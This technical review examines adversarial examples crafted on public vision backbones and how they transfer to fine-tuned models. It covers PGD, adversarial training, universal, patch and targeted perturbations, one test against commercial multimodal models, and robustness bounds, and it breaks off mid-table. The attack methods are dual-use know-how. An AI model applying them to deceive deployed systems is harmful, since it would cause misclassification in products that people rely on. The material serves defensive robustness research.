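# Defending fine-tuned models against adversarial attacks made on their public backbone

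## Shared backbones, adversarial examples and what an attacker knows

A backbone is a neural network that a developer trains on broad data and releases for others to reuse. It turns an input, usually an image, into a feature vector, a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers summarising it. An adopter downloads the backbone, adds a much smaller network (the head) on top and trains the combination for a particular task, such as telling road signs apart. Pre-training a backbone takes a lot of data and computing power, so many adopters start from the same few public backbones.

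Attackers can download the public backbone too, and use it to find small changes to an image that disturb the feature vector. They can then try the altered image on adapted models they have never seen. The backbone's developer can defend against this by hardening the backbone before release. An adopter can harden the model during adaptation or filter each input before it reaches the model (input purification). Hardening the backbone is the most attractive option in principle, because one developer would do the work once for everybody. The main open question is whether the protection carries over to the models that other people build from the backbone.

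### From backbone to adapted model

If g is the backbone and h is the head, the adapted model's output for an image x is h(g(x)). *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same setup. Adaptation means choosing weights that make a loss small on the adopter's data. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Adaptation methods differ in which weights they train.

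Linear probing trains a linear head on a frozen backbone. ResNet-18, the small image network in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, produces 512 features, so a linear head for ten classes has 5,130 weights, compared with about 11 million in the backbone. Full fine-tuning trains both the head and the backbone. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning falls between the two and trains a small number of added or selected weights. Low-rank adaptation, a common version, freezes a large weight matrix and adds to it the product of two thin trainable matrices. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8, this trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824, or about 2%.

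The choice between linear probing and full fine-tuning matters for security because a linearly probed model contains the public backbone unchanged. An attacker who has downloaded that backbone lacks only the last layer, a situation Zhou and colleagues call "quasi-white-box". Full fine-tuning changes the backbone's weights, so the attacker is working from a network that is similar to the target but not identical.

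### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still classify it correctly. The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the alteration. For images, it usually caps the change to each colour value separately (the ℓ∞ norm), so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Budgets differ between papers, from 8/255 to 10/255 in Zhou and colleagues' tests and 16/255 in some transfer benchmarks, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

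*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reviews early explanations of why such a small change can matter, which pointed to the roughly linear behaviour of deep networks. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. Suppose a score depends linearly on all of them, with weights of average size 0.001 and values scaled from 0 to 1. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by about 4.7, which can easily be enough to change the answer.

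The standard way to find such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite the name, the attack climbs: it looks for the perturbation that makes the loss largest. Each step has the form

x_new = clip( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x_old, y)) )

where L is the loss, θ the model's weights, y the correct label, α the step size and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign keeps only the direction, up or down, for each colour value. The clip then pulls back any value that has left the budget.

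If a colour value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2, the value may range from 112 to 128. Suppose a random start puts it at 123 and the loss rises with brightness. Three steps then give 125, 127 and 129, and clipping reduces 129 to 128. If the gradient then changes sign because other values in the image have changed too, the next step gives 126. The attack updates all 150,528 values at once in this way. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the version with a single step of size ε.

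An attacker who holds only the backbone has no label and no task loss, but can run the same procedure with a different loss. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) uses one minus the cosine similarity between the clean and altered feature vectors, so that each step turns the altered features further from the clean ones. The random start is necessary with this loss because the two vectors are identical at the clean image, where the gradient is therefore zero. The literature calls such an image a downstream-agnostic adversarial example when it is meant to fool any model adapted from the backbone. Some attacks look for a universal perturbation, which is one fixed change that works on many images.

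However, moving g(x) a long way does not guarantee that h(g(x)) changes, because a given head may be insensitive to the direction of the move. The attacker assumes that most heads will be sensitive to it.

### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main defence the form it still has:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

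The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the worst perturbation δ for the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch, updates the weights once on the result, and then runs PGD against the new weights on the next batch.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. If it found the exact maximum, a small enough loss would guarantee that no perturbation within the budget succeeds. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses were tightly bunched, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would do no better, and the restarts are decent evidence for this but not a proof.

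The extra computation comes from the inner loop, where each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, on top of the pass that updates the weights. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) gives the number of backward passes as three times the ordinary number for two steps and four times for three steps; by the same count, ten steps would need eleven times as many. The steps can't run in parallel, since each one starts from the image the previous one produced. In timings from *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026), an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes 13.4 seconds with three steps and roughly 110 seconds with forty.

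One-step training takes much less compute but can fail abruptly. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes this failure, called catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to almost zero while accuracy against the one-step attack rises, sometimes above the accuracy on clean images. The model has learned to handle one particular perturbation size and little else, so it would look excellent if tested only with the attack used in training.

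Adversarial training also tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. Mądry and colleagues' larger network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that adversarial training adds no computation at prediction time, whereas a purifier adds some for every input. For a robust backbone, the developer must multiply the computation used in pre-training, which is the most computationally demanding stage.

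### Four levels of attacker

| Attacker | What the attacker has | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| No access | Neither the adapted model nor its backbone; at most, permission to submit inputs | Make examples on some other model, or search by repeated queries |
| Backbone only | The public backbone's weights | Push feature vectors away from their clean positions, or train a stand-in head |
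| White-box | Every weight of the adapted model | Follow the exact gradient of the model's own loss |
| Adaptive | Knowledge of the defence as well | Design the attack around the defence |

The second row covers attackers with varying amounts of knowledge. Some backbone-only attackers also have the pre-training data, as the developer's own staff would. Arakelyan and colleagues use "grey-box" for everything between no knowledge and full knowledge. They vary what else the attacker knows: the adopter's data set, whether the adopter trained the whole network or just the head, and how many layers the head has.

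The last row, knowledge of the defence, is more a separate kind of knowledge than a step up from the third row. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies adaptive attacks as white-box. But with a public backbone, an attacker might know that an adopter runs a particular published purifier, and have a copy of it, without having the adopted model's weights. Knowledge of the defence gets its own row because so many defences have failed once somebody took them into account. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each, and they recommend testing defences this way rather than running through well-known attacks.

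### Why resisting transferred examples is the lesser achievement

Attackers in the first two rows depend on transfer. They compute an example on one model, the surrogate, and hope that it fools another. A white-box attacker can use all of those examples and also search for better ones, so accuracy against the best white-box attack cannot exceed accuracy against a transferred attack at the same budget. The gap can be very large, since a transferred example may fail just because it was computed on a different model.

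Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, used an iterated form of FGSM to make adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tested them on undefended models. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time on the ResNet-50 itself, 36.5% on VGG-16, another convolutional network, and 7.5% on a vision transformer. A better transfer method in the same benchmark raised the success rate on the transformer to 46.3%, so most of its apparent resistance to the first attack came from the attack's weakness.

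Adversarially trained models also show the gap. Under seven-step PGD, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against a white-box attack. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the adversarial examples came from an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when they came from a copy with only ordinary training.

The widest gap between transfer and white-box robustness comes from a defence built only against transfer attacks. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on adversarial examples made in advance from four public models. The classifier scored 96.1% on clean images and 88.6% under the strongest of 264 transfer attacks, but white-box PGD with enough steps reduced its accuracy to 0%. The surrogates were public classifiers for the same task, not backbones, so the 88.6% doesn't directly measure robustness to examples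 made on a backbone. The result still shows that a model can do well against transfer attacks and fail completely against a white-box one.

Sitawarin and colleagues would argue that white-box attackers are mostly confined to research, and that a defence with almost no loss of clean accuracy is worth having against the attacks people can easily mount. That is a fair argument when the weights stay secret, a condition they state. A public backbone weakens that condition from the start, and under linear probing nearly all the weights are already public.

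### Measuring the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share after a stated attack at a stated budget, so it depends on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues' network scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. A published figure is an upper limit that a stronger attack may lower.

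Attack success rate has two common definitions. Arakelyan and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, count every altered input that the model gets wrong. This rate equals 100% minus robust accuracy on the same inputs, and it includes images that the model got wrong before the attack. Zhou and colleagues count every input whose prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right.

One of Zhou and colleagues' runs shows how misleading the success rate can be on its own. They trained a head with too low a learning rate, and the resulting model had 45.56% clean accuracy and 42.00% robust accuracy. It got 58% of the attacked images wrong, mostly because it was a poor classifier to begin with. The attack lowered accuracy by only 3.56 points. The success rate, which counts changed predictions, was 22.99%, and by itself could suggest that the model withstood 77% of attacks. Because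 the net loss in accuracy was so small, at least 9.7 points of those changes must have been on images that the model already had wrong.

If every changed prediction counts as a successful attack, a useless model that gives the same answer to every input has an attack success rate of zero. Clean and robust accuracy, reported together, are harder to misread.

### Three questions to keep apart

To test whether an attack transfers, researchers compute adversarial examples from an ordinary public backbone and count the errors they cause in models adapted from it. A high count shows that sharing the backbone is a risk, but this test doesn't measure whether a hardened backbone would have helped.

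To test whether a backbone's robustness transfers, researchers adapt a robust backbone in the ordinary way and attack the finished model. The result depends heavily on which attacker they choose. If adversarial examples computed on the backbone fail against the adapted model, the model may have kept the backbone's resistance, or fine-tuning may have changed the weights enough that the examples no longer work. A white-box attack on the adapted model can distinguish these cases.

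An adopter could try to add robustness later through adversarial training during adaptation, usually on far less data than the developer had. This might work only if the backbone was already robust, in which case the developer's choice would limit what every adopter could achieve. If it also works on backbones that were never robust, hardening before release would matter less.

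## Measurements of how attacks on a backbone carry over to adapted models

Attacks on a public backbone carry over to adapted models because adaptation leaves much of the backbone unchanged. Linear probing changes none of its weights. Full fine-tuning changes all of them, but usually by small amounts, so an image that greatly changes the original backbone's features tends to change the fine-tuned features too.

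Researchers have measured error rates on hundreds of adapted models under attacks made on their backbones, and most of the rates are high. The rates vary with the adaptation method and the layer the attacker targets. Some are inflated because they include mistakes the model would have made without any attack.

### Why perturbations survive fine-tuning

*Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, 2022) measured how much fine-tuning changes each layer of three backbones, two ResNets and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches). The measure for each layer was the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes (the Frobenius norm). The layers nearest the image changed least. These layers respond to edges and textures, which most photographs share, so they need little adjustment for a new task.

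The attack results fit this explanation. Perturbations aimed at the earliest layers caused the most errors in fine-tuned models, while those aimed at the middle layers were more effective on ImageNet, the backbones' pre-training data. The perturbation that most damages a backbone therefore does not always transfer best.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pretrain to Pain*, describe the same effect in terms of gradients. They treat the backbone as a chain of m blocks, each with a matrix of derivatives (its Jacobian), J₁ to J_m. An attacker who follows the public backbone's gradient multiplies these matrices together. If fine-tuning changes the matrix of block i by D_i, the attacker's gradient differs from the one needed for the adapted model through the term

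(J_m + D_m) ··· (J₁ + D₁) − J_m ··· J₁

If the backbone is frozen, every D_i is zero, so the term vanishes and the attacker lacks only the head's contribution. Small changes in many blocks can compound when the backbone is fine-tuned. The formula explains why transfer weakens as the weights change, but it does not bound the mismatch and cannot be used to predict a success rate.

An earlier experiment had already linked transfer to fine-tuning. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, trained pairs of classifiers on related data sets, such as two collections of handwritten digits. In some pairs they trained the two models independently, and in others they fine-tuned the second from the first or both from a common ancestor. They then made FGSM examples on one model and tried them on the other. Their measure of transfer was

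γ = (a_b − a_w) / a_w

where a_b is the target's accuracy on the transferred examples and a_w its accuracy under a white-box attack. A model with 20% accuracy under the white-box attack and 30% on the transferred examples has a γ of 0.5, and a γ of zero means that the transferred examples do just as much harm. Examples transferred better between models related by fine-tuning than between independently trained ones.

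Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved accuracy under white-box FGSM. FGSM is a weak, one-step attack, so the improvement is little evidence of robustness to PGD. An adopter who tested only with FGSM would still have concluded that the public backbone made the model safer.

### Universal perturbations

The first attacks designed for this setting were universal perturbations. Ban and Dong chose the perturbation δ that makes the first layer's output as large as possible, averaged over the pre-training images:

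max over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.05, of the average over x of ‖g₁(x + δ)‖²

Here g₁ is the first layer of the backbone. One variant adds the second layer. Another, which did best on average, uses only the first layer and mixes in images of pure noise with varying brightness and contrast, to make the perturbation depend less on the statistics of the pre-training data. The attacker needs no labels and no knowledge of the adopter's task.

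The budget of 0.05 (12.75/255) is larger than in most later studies. Over ten classification tasks, the variant with noise images gave the fine-tuned models an average total error rate on attacked images of 77.8% with a ResNet-50 backbone, 72.2% with a ResNet-101 and 95.3% with the vision transformer. The best rival universal perturbations reached 69.3%, 59.3% and 77.7%. Results varied widely between tasks. With the ResNet-101, the error rate was 11.4% on one task and 95.0% on another.

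Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, removed the need for the pre-training data. Their attack, AdvEncoder, trains a generator, a network that turns a fixed random input into a single perturbation. The training loss has one term that pushes the features of altered images away from those of the clean images, one that pushes their fine textures apart, since image classifiers rely heavily on texture, and one that keeps the alteration small. The attacker trains the generator on whatever images are available, and these tests used CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

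The targets were small ResNet-18 backbones pre-trained on either CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with 14 self-supervised methods, which need no labels. At a budget of 10/255, the attack's success rate, averaged over eight combinations of attacker's data and adopter's task, ranged from 61% to 88% across the CIFAR-10 backbones and from 67% to 83% across the ImageNet ones. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 30% to 97%. The attack usually worked better when its generator was trained on ImageNet rather than CIFAR-10.

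The same generator can produce a patch, a square that covers 3% of the image. Patches averaged 78% to 94% on the CIFAR-10 backbones and 91% to 95% on the ImageNet ones. A patch is easy to see, but an attacker could print it and attach it to an object, which is much harder to do with a faint change to every pixel.

AdvEncoder also disrupted image retrieval, which uses feature vectors to find similar pictures. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, retrieval precision fell from 63–81% to 22–25%. The perturbations and patches still worked after Zhou, Hu and colleagues fully fine-tuned a backbone on each of the four classification tasks, and also after they removed up to 70% of the network's parameters.

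### What else an attacker needs to know

An attacker who knows the backbone could build a closer copy of the target if the adopter has also published the data set or described the training procedure. In the largest of these studies, Arakelyan and colleagues measured how much this information would help.

The researchers trained 352 adapted models from 21 public backbones, which covered AlexNet (an early convolutional network), ResNets and two small vision transformers. The adopters' tasks were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two more specialised sets, photographs of flowers and of pets. Each model had one or three new classification layers, and the researchers trained either those layers alone or the whole network. Each model served as a target, with the other models from the same backbone as the attacker's surrogates. For example, a surrogate that matched the target in everything except the data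 set represented an attacker who had guessed the data set wrongly. This gave about 20,000 comparisons between targets and surrogates.

The attacker's success fell most when the attacker did not know whether the adopter had trained the whole network. Not knowing the data set reduced it less, and not knowing the number of classification layers hardly mattered. Adversarial examples made on surrogate models were nearly as effective as white-box attacks when the target's backbone was frozen, but much weaker when the adopter had trained the whole network. In that second case, knowing more about the target made almost no difference.

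The backbone attack, which pushes the features apart by cosine similarity and uses no surrogate, beat almost all the surrogate attacks and approached white-box performance across the training modes, data sets and head depths tested. A likely reason is that an example made on a surrogate only has to cross that surrogate's boundary between classes, which may lie elsewhere in the target. The backbone attack has no boundary to cross, so it keeps pushing the features apart. It also changed the target's output probabilities more, on average, than a white-box attack did.

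Arakelyan and colleagues show the backbone attack's success only in charts, but they tabulate average transfer rates for each backbone. Across the 21 backbones, these rates average 63% on CIFAR-10, 80% on CIFAR-100, 47% on pets and 29% on flowers. Five of the backbones were trained to predict the colours of grey images, and their rates were 88% to 90% on CIFAR-10 and 98% to 99% on CIFAR-100. Without those five, the CIFAR averages drop to 54% and 74%. The rates count all wrong answers, so a backbone with poor features would have a high rate even if the attack did nothing. The table doesn't give clean accuracy, so readers can't tell how much of the error the attack caused.

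The comparison with attackers who lack the backbone is also weaker than it sounds, because the attack used to represent them was allowed only ten queries per image. That attack was Square Attack, which searches by submitting altered images to the target model and observing its outputs. Arakelyan and colleagues say such attacks usually need between 1,000 and 100,000 queries, so their result shows only that having the backbone is better than having ten queries.

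The researchers claim that knowing the backbone's weights helps an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about the target. To test this, they trained two matching sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, changing only the batch size, which is the number of images processed per training step. One set served as the targets, and the other as surrogates for an attacker who knew the whole training recipe but not the final weights. On average, the attack made on the backbone did at least as well as the attack made on the matching surrogate.

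However, the surrogates came from the same backbone as the targets, so both attackers had its weights. The experiment therefore shows that knowing the recipe adds little once an attacker has the backbone. It doesn't show how much the recipe would help an attacker who lacks the backbone, and it covers only one backbone. An adopter can still conclude that keeping the data set and training details secret gives little protection if the attacker can identify the backbone.

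### One altered image against several tasks

Many systems use the same backbone for quite different tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one altered image could defeat several such systems. The attack used 50 steps of PGD to reduce the cosine similarity between clean and altered features, after subtracting the average feature vector from both. Without this subtraction, cosine similarity would be misleading for the backbones whose features are not centred on zero.

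The perturbation budget was 8/255. The researchers also fixed the average distortion at a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 brightness steps.

One experiment used the smallest version of DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, and kept the backbone frozen while training one head for classification and another for segmentation, which labels every pixel. An attack on the backbone cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1%. It also cut the segmentation score, which measures overlap with the correct regions, from 81.4 to 11.6.

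An attacker who knew the classification head could do only slightly better on classification than one who didn't, reducing accuracy to 0.0%. An attack built for the segmentation head reduced the segmentation score to 9.2 but left classification accuracy at 40.6%. When the backbone is frozen, an attacker loses very little by not knowing the task, and an image altered without that knowledge works against more systems.

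Ordinary image damage had a much smaller effect. Blurring lowered classification accuracy to 94.5% and heavy JPEG compression to 95.8%, so an adopter who tested only with common distortions would not have discovered the vulnerability to attack.

Larger backbones were only slightly more resistant to the attack. In a retrieval test on photographs of Oxford buildings, precision on the easy queries fell from 82.1% to 0.6% with the smallest DINOv2 and from 85.2% to 7.4% with the largest, which has over a billion parameters. The attack also affected CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its accuracy at classifying images without task-specific training fell from 56.0% to 0.03%.

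Pulfer and colleagues found that adversarial images made on one backbone seldom worked on a different one, so an attacker has to identify the target model's backbone. The images also lost their effect after changes such as resizing or flipping, which makes the attack less practical outside the laboratory.

Lu and colleagues extended the evidence to video with an attack that pushes each frame's features away from their clean position and disrupts the continuity between neighbouring frames. They tested it on 24 tasks at a budget of 8/255. One task was action detection, in which a model has to find when an action starts and ends. On a standard benchmark, three detectors with frozen backbones each fell from about 50% average precision to below 0.5%. A fourth detector, AdaTAD, had a fine-tuned backbone. Its precision fell from 53.2% to 3.1%, compared with 14.2% under the strongest earlier attack.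 These attacks used only four gradient steps.

For the other tasks, in which language models answer questions about video, Lu and colleagues counted only answers that had been correct before the attack, a cleaner measure than total error. Over 20 tasks, the attack changed an average of 42.1% of VideoLLaVA's correct answers. The rate was 20% for questions about changes of state and 79% for questions about fine-grained actions. The attack's effect was evidently less uniform with a large language model on top of the backbone than with a small detection head.

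### Choosing the wrong answer

An attacker without the adopter's labels can still choose what the model will mistake an image for. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, start from a "threat image", such as a picture of a horse, and alter other images until the backbone gives them nearly the same features. Whatever label the adapted model gives the horse, it should then give the altered images as well. A generator produces a separate perturbation for each image, and its training loss is

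2 · ‖g(x + δ) − g(x_t)‖ + ‖δ‖

where x_t is the threat image. The second term keeps the alteration small.

Matching an image's features to those of a target image avoids a weakness of untargeted attacks, which can move features far in a direction that the head ignores. If two images have identical features, any head on a frozen backbone gives them the same output. In practice the features only come close, so success depends on how close they get and how sharply the head's output changes around that point.

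Lei and colleagues tested ten ResNet-18 backbones pre-trained on CIFAR-10. The share of altered images that received the threat image's label averaged between 61% and 100%, depending on the attacker's and adopter's data sets. The lowest single result was 21%. Nine other randomly chosen threat images gave averages between 84% and 100%. CLIP, a larger model, was no more resistant, with averages between 89% and nearly 100%.

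A single perturbation shared by all images was far less reliable. It averaged 9% on one data set and 76% on another, compared with nearly 100% for the generator. Steering different images to the same point in feature space apparently requires a different perturbation for each.

The paper gives no number for the perturbation budget, so these rates aren't comparable with those of the other attacks. Lei and colleagues note that weighting the first term 5 instead of 2 makes the perturbations noticeable. Most of the backbones were also small and trained on small images. Still, a reliable targeted attack would be more serious than an untargeted one, because the attacker could choose a mistake that benefits them.

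### Does training more of the weights help?

*Downstream Transfer Attack* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared full fine-tuning with two parameter-efficient methods, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable modules beside the frozen layers. It attacked vision transformers that had been pre-trained with three different methods and adapted to ten data sets, using a perturbation budget of 10/255.

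The attack chooses which layers to disturb for each image. It first attacks the earliest layer for three steps and stops if the average cosine similarity between clean and altered features falls below 0.25. Otherwise it attacks all the layers from a third of the way up the network at once, picks the four whose features changed most, and runs again on those four. The most vulnerable layers depended on the pre-training method. They were the first three for MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images; the seventh to ninth for DINO, which learns without labels by comparing views of an image; and the last two for AugReg, which learns from labelled images.

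When Zheng and colleagues ran Ban and Dong's universal perturbation, an early-layer attack, on fully fine-tuned models, the error rate was 94.7% with MAE but only 34.4% with AugReg and 23.0% with DINO. The transformer in Ban and Dong's main tests was an MAE model, so their 95.3% is better read as a result for MAE than for transformers in general.

Zheng and colleagues' own attack produced average error rates across all tests of 93.1% after full fine-tuning, 95.2% after LoRA and 95.3% after AdaptFormer. They conclude that parameter-efficient methods leave models more exposed because the frozen backbone keeps more of its original weaknesses. The difference is only about two points, partly because an error rate of 93% has little room to rise. Ban and Dong's weaker attack produced average error rates of 50.7%, 63.2% and 66.5% for the same three methods.

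The pattern doesn't hold for every backbone. DINO models were clearly safer after full fine-tuning, especially on photographs of house numbers, where the error rate was 37%, compared with 78% for LoRA and 90% for AdaptFormer. For AugReg, full fine-tuning was very slightly worse.

Pulfer and colleagues made the same comparison and found a far larger difference. The table gives both sets of results as the percentage of attacked images that the adapted model got wrong.

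| Study | Backbone | Frozen | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | AugReg | not tested | 95.8 | 96.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues | MAE | not tested | 95.6 | 94.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | DINO | not tested | 94.3 | 88.1 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | DINOv2 | 99.8 | 89.6 | 7.6 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | MAE | 93.8 | 84.4 | 12.7 |
| Pulfer and colleagues | MSN | 90.1 | 86.0 | 15.5 |

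LoRA gives little protection in both studies. Their results for full fine-tuning conflict almost completely, even for MAE, which both tested. The difference in perturbation budget, 10/255 against 8/255 with a further limit on average distortion, seems too small to explain a drop from 95% to 13%.

One plausible explanation is which layer each attack targeted. Pulfer and colleagues disturbed the backbone's final output, which depends on the layers that fine-tuning changes most. Zheng and colleagues could target earlier layers, which were the most vulnerable ones in MAE.

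The amount of training is another possible explanation. Pulfer and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet, which has well over a million images and can move the weights much further than a small data set can. The targeted attack's results support this explanation. That attack also aimed at the backbone's final output, but it succeeded 84% to 100% of the time after Lei and colleagues fine-tuned the backbones on STL-10, which has about 5,000 labelled training images. Running both attacks on the same fine-tuned models would show how much each factor contributes.

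Until somebody does, an adopter shouldn't count on full fine-tuning as a defence. The low error rates in the table show only that one set of adversarial examples stopped working after fine-tuning changed the weights. The attacker used neither the fine-tuned model's weights nor the layers that had changed least, so the model may still be easy to attack.

### Evidence from commercial products

Lu and colleagues also tried their video attack on two commercial models. They used SigLIP, a public image encoder, to make the altered videos, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of their other tests. They then asked the models to recognise the actions shown. The attack changed 48.8% of the correct answers from Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% of those from GPT5-mini. Their tests on this benchmark used 100 videos per task, so both percentages could easily be off by ten points.

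The experiment shows that adversarial examples made on a public encoder can affect a commercial product. It doesn't show that either product was adapted from SigLIP, and the examples may have worked through ordinary transfer between unrelated models. Researchers ran the experiment as a test, so it isn't a case of criminal misuse.

*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in text-only systems, where fine-tuned language models inherit weaknesses from their public base model.

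## What theory says about a head on a robust backbone

Attacks made on a public backbone work by moving its features a long way. Developers adversarially train the backbone to keep those movements small, and theory shows how small they must be to protect a model that someone else builds on it. For a linear head on a frozen backbone, the condition is simple enough to check for each image. It applies to white-box attackers as well as backbone-only ones, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker found the perturbation.

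The guarantee is hard to use because it requires knowing how far the features can move in the worst case, and running an attack gives only a lower bound on that distance. It also no longer applies once the adopter fine-tunes the backbone.

### The adversarial sensitivity score

*On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) studies models of the form f(x) = W g(x), where g is the backbone and W is the weight matrix of a linear head. The model outputs one number per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. Row W_j holds the weights for class j.

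Their measure of a backbone's robustness is the adversarial sensitivity score. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any perturbation within the budget can move the feature vector, and then averages over n images:

S = (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖g(xᵢ + δ) − g(xᵢ)‖₂

Estimating the score requires neither labels nor a head, so a developer can do it before release, and an adopter can do it on their own images before training anything.

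Theorem 1 uses the score to limit how much an attack can raise the average loss. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

L_adv − L ≤ C₁ · N(W) · S + C₂ · √( ln(2/ρ) / 2n )

Here L is the clean loss and L_adv is the loss under the worst attack. C₁ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, N(W) measures the size of the head's weights, and C₂ is the largest possible loss. For cross-entropy, C₁ is 2 and N(W) is the length of the longest row of W.

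The proof bounds how much a perturbation can raise the loss. If the feature vector shifts by Δ, logit j changes by W_j · Δ, which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to ‖W_j‖ · ‖Δ‖ in size. The loss can rise by at most C₁ times the largest logit change, and averaging over the images gives the first term. The second term accounts for the difference between the sampled images and the population they came from. With 10,000 test images and ρ = 0.05, it is about 0.014 times C₂. An adopter interested only in the sampled images can leave it out.

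Theorem 1 gives a reason to keep the head's weights small. Nern and colleagues tested this by penalizing large weights when they trained heads on robust backbones. In one case, the longest row of the head's weight matrix shrank from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46.

However, a smaller rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Halving every weight in a linear head halves every logit, so the model becomes less confident but predicts the same class for every image, attacked or not. The experiment with penalised weights compared losses, not robust accuracy, so some of the improvement may be only a change in confidence.

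### When a single prediction is safe

Theorem 2 concerns predictions instead of losses, and rescaling the head does not affect it. Suppose the model assigns image x to class y. The prediction survives a perturbation δ if, for every other class j,

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) / ‖W_y − W_j‖₂

The numerator on the right is the logit margin, which is the logit of class y minus the logit of class j. Halving the weights halves both the margin and the denominator, so their ratio stays the same.

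To derive the condition, write Δ for the feature shift g(x + δ) − g(x). After the attack, the lead of class y over class j is

f(x + δ)_y − f(x + δ)_j = ( f(x)_y − f(x)_j ) + (W_y − W_j) · Δ

By Cauchy-Schwarz, the last product is at least −‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖Δ‖. The lead therefore stays positive as long as ‖W_y − W_j‖ · ‖Δ‖ is less than the original margin, and dividing by ‖W_y − W_j‖ gives the condition. At exact equality the two classes could tie. Most linear heads also add a constant to each logit, but the argument still works because the constants are part of the margin and do not change under attack.

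If the margin is 3 and the weight difference has length 2, no feature shift shorter than 3/2 = 1.5 can change the prediction. A shift of 1.0, for example, reduces the margin by at most 2, leaving at least 1. A shift of 2.0 reduces the margin by 4 and changes the prediction if it points straight at the boundary between the two classes. At 60 degrees to that direction, it reduces the margin by only 2, and at a right angle it has no effect on the margin. The condition therefore doesn't determine whether a shift of 2.0 changes the prediction.

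The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a head may be insensitive to the directions in which the features move. An adopter also has to check the condition against every other class, since the class with the second-highest logit does not always have the nearest boundary.

The developer influences the left side of the inequality by making the features hard for an attacker to move, but the right side depends on the adopter's task and head, which the developer never sees. A robust backbone can't guarantee a robust model if the adopter's classes lie close together in the backbone's feature space.

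### Checking the theorems on real backbones

Nern and colleagues trained linear heads on two adversarially trained backbones from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. One backbone was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and the other on ImageNet. The adopters' tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of buildings and landscapes). The researchers used 20-step PGD both to attack the finished models and to estimate the sensitivity scores.

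The perturbation budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one, so the top and bottom halves of the table are not comparable. The Theorem 1 column gives the bound, 2 · N(W) · S, calculated from the published weights and scores.

| Backbone | Adopter's task | Sensitivity score | Rise in loss | Theorem 1 bound | Robust accuracy | Images meeting Theorem 2's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
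| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 8.6 | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 0.80 | 19.4 | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 0.47 | 6.5 | 56.8% | 26.3% |
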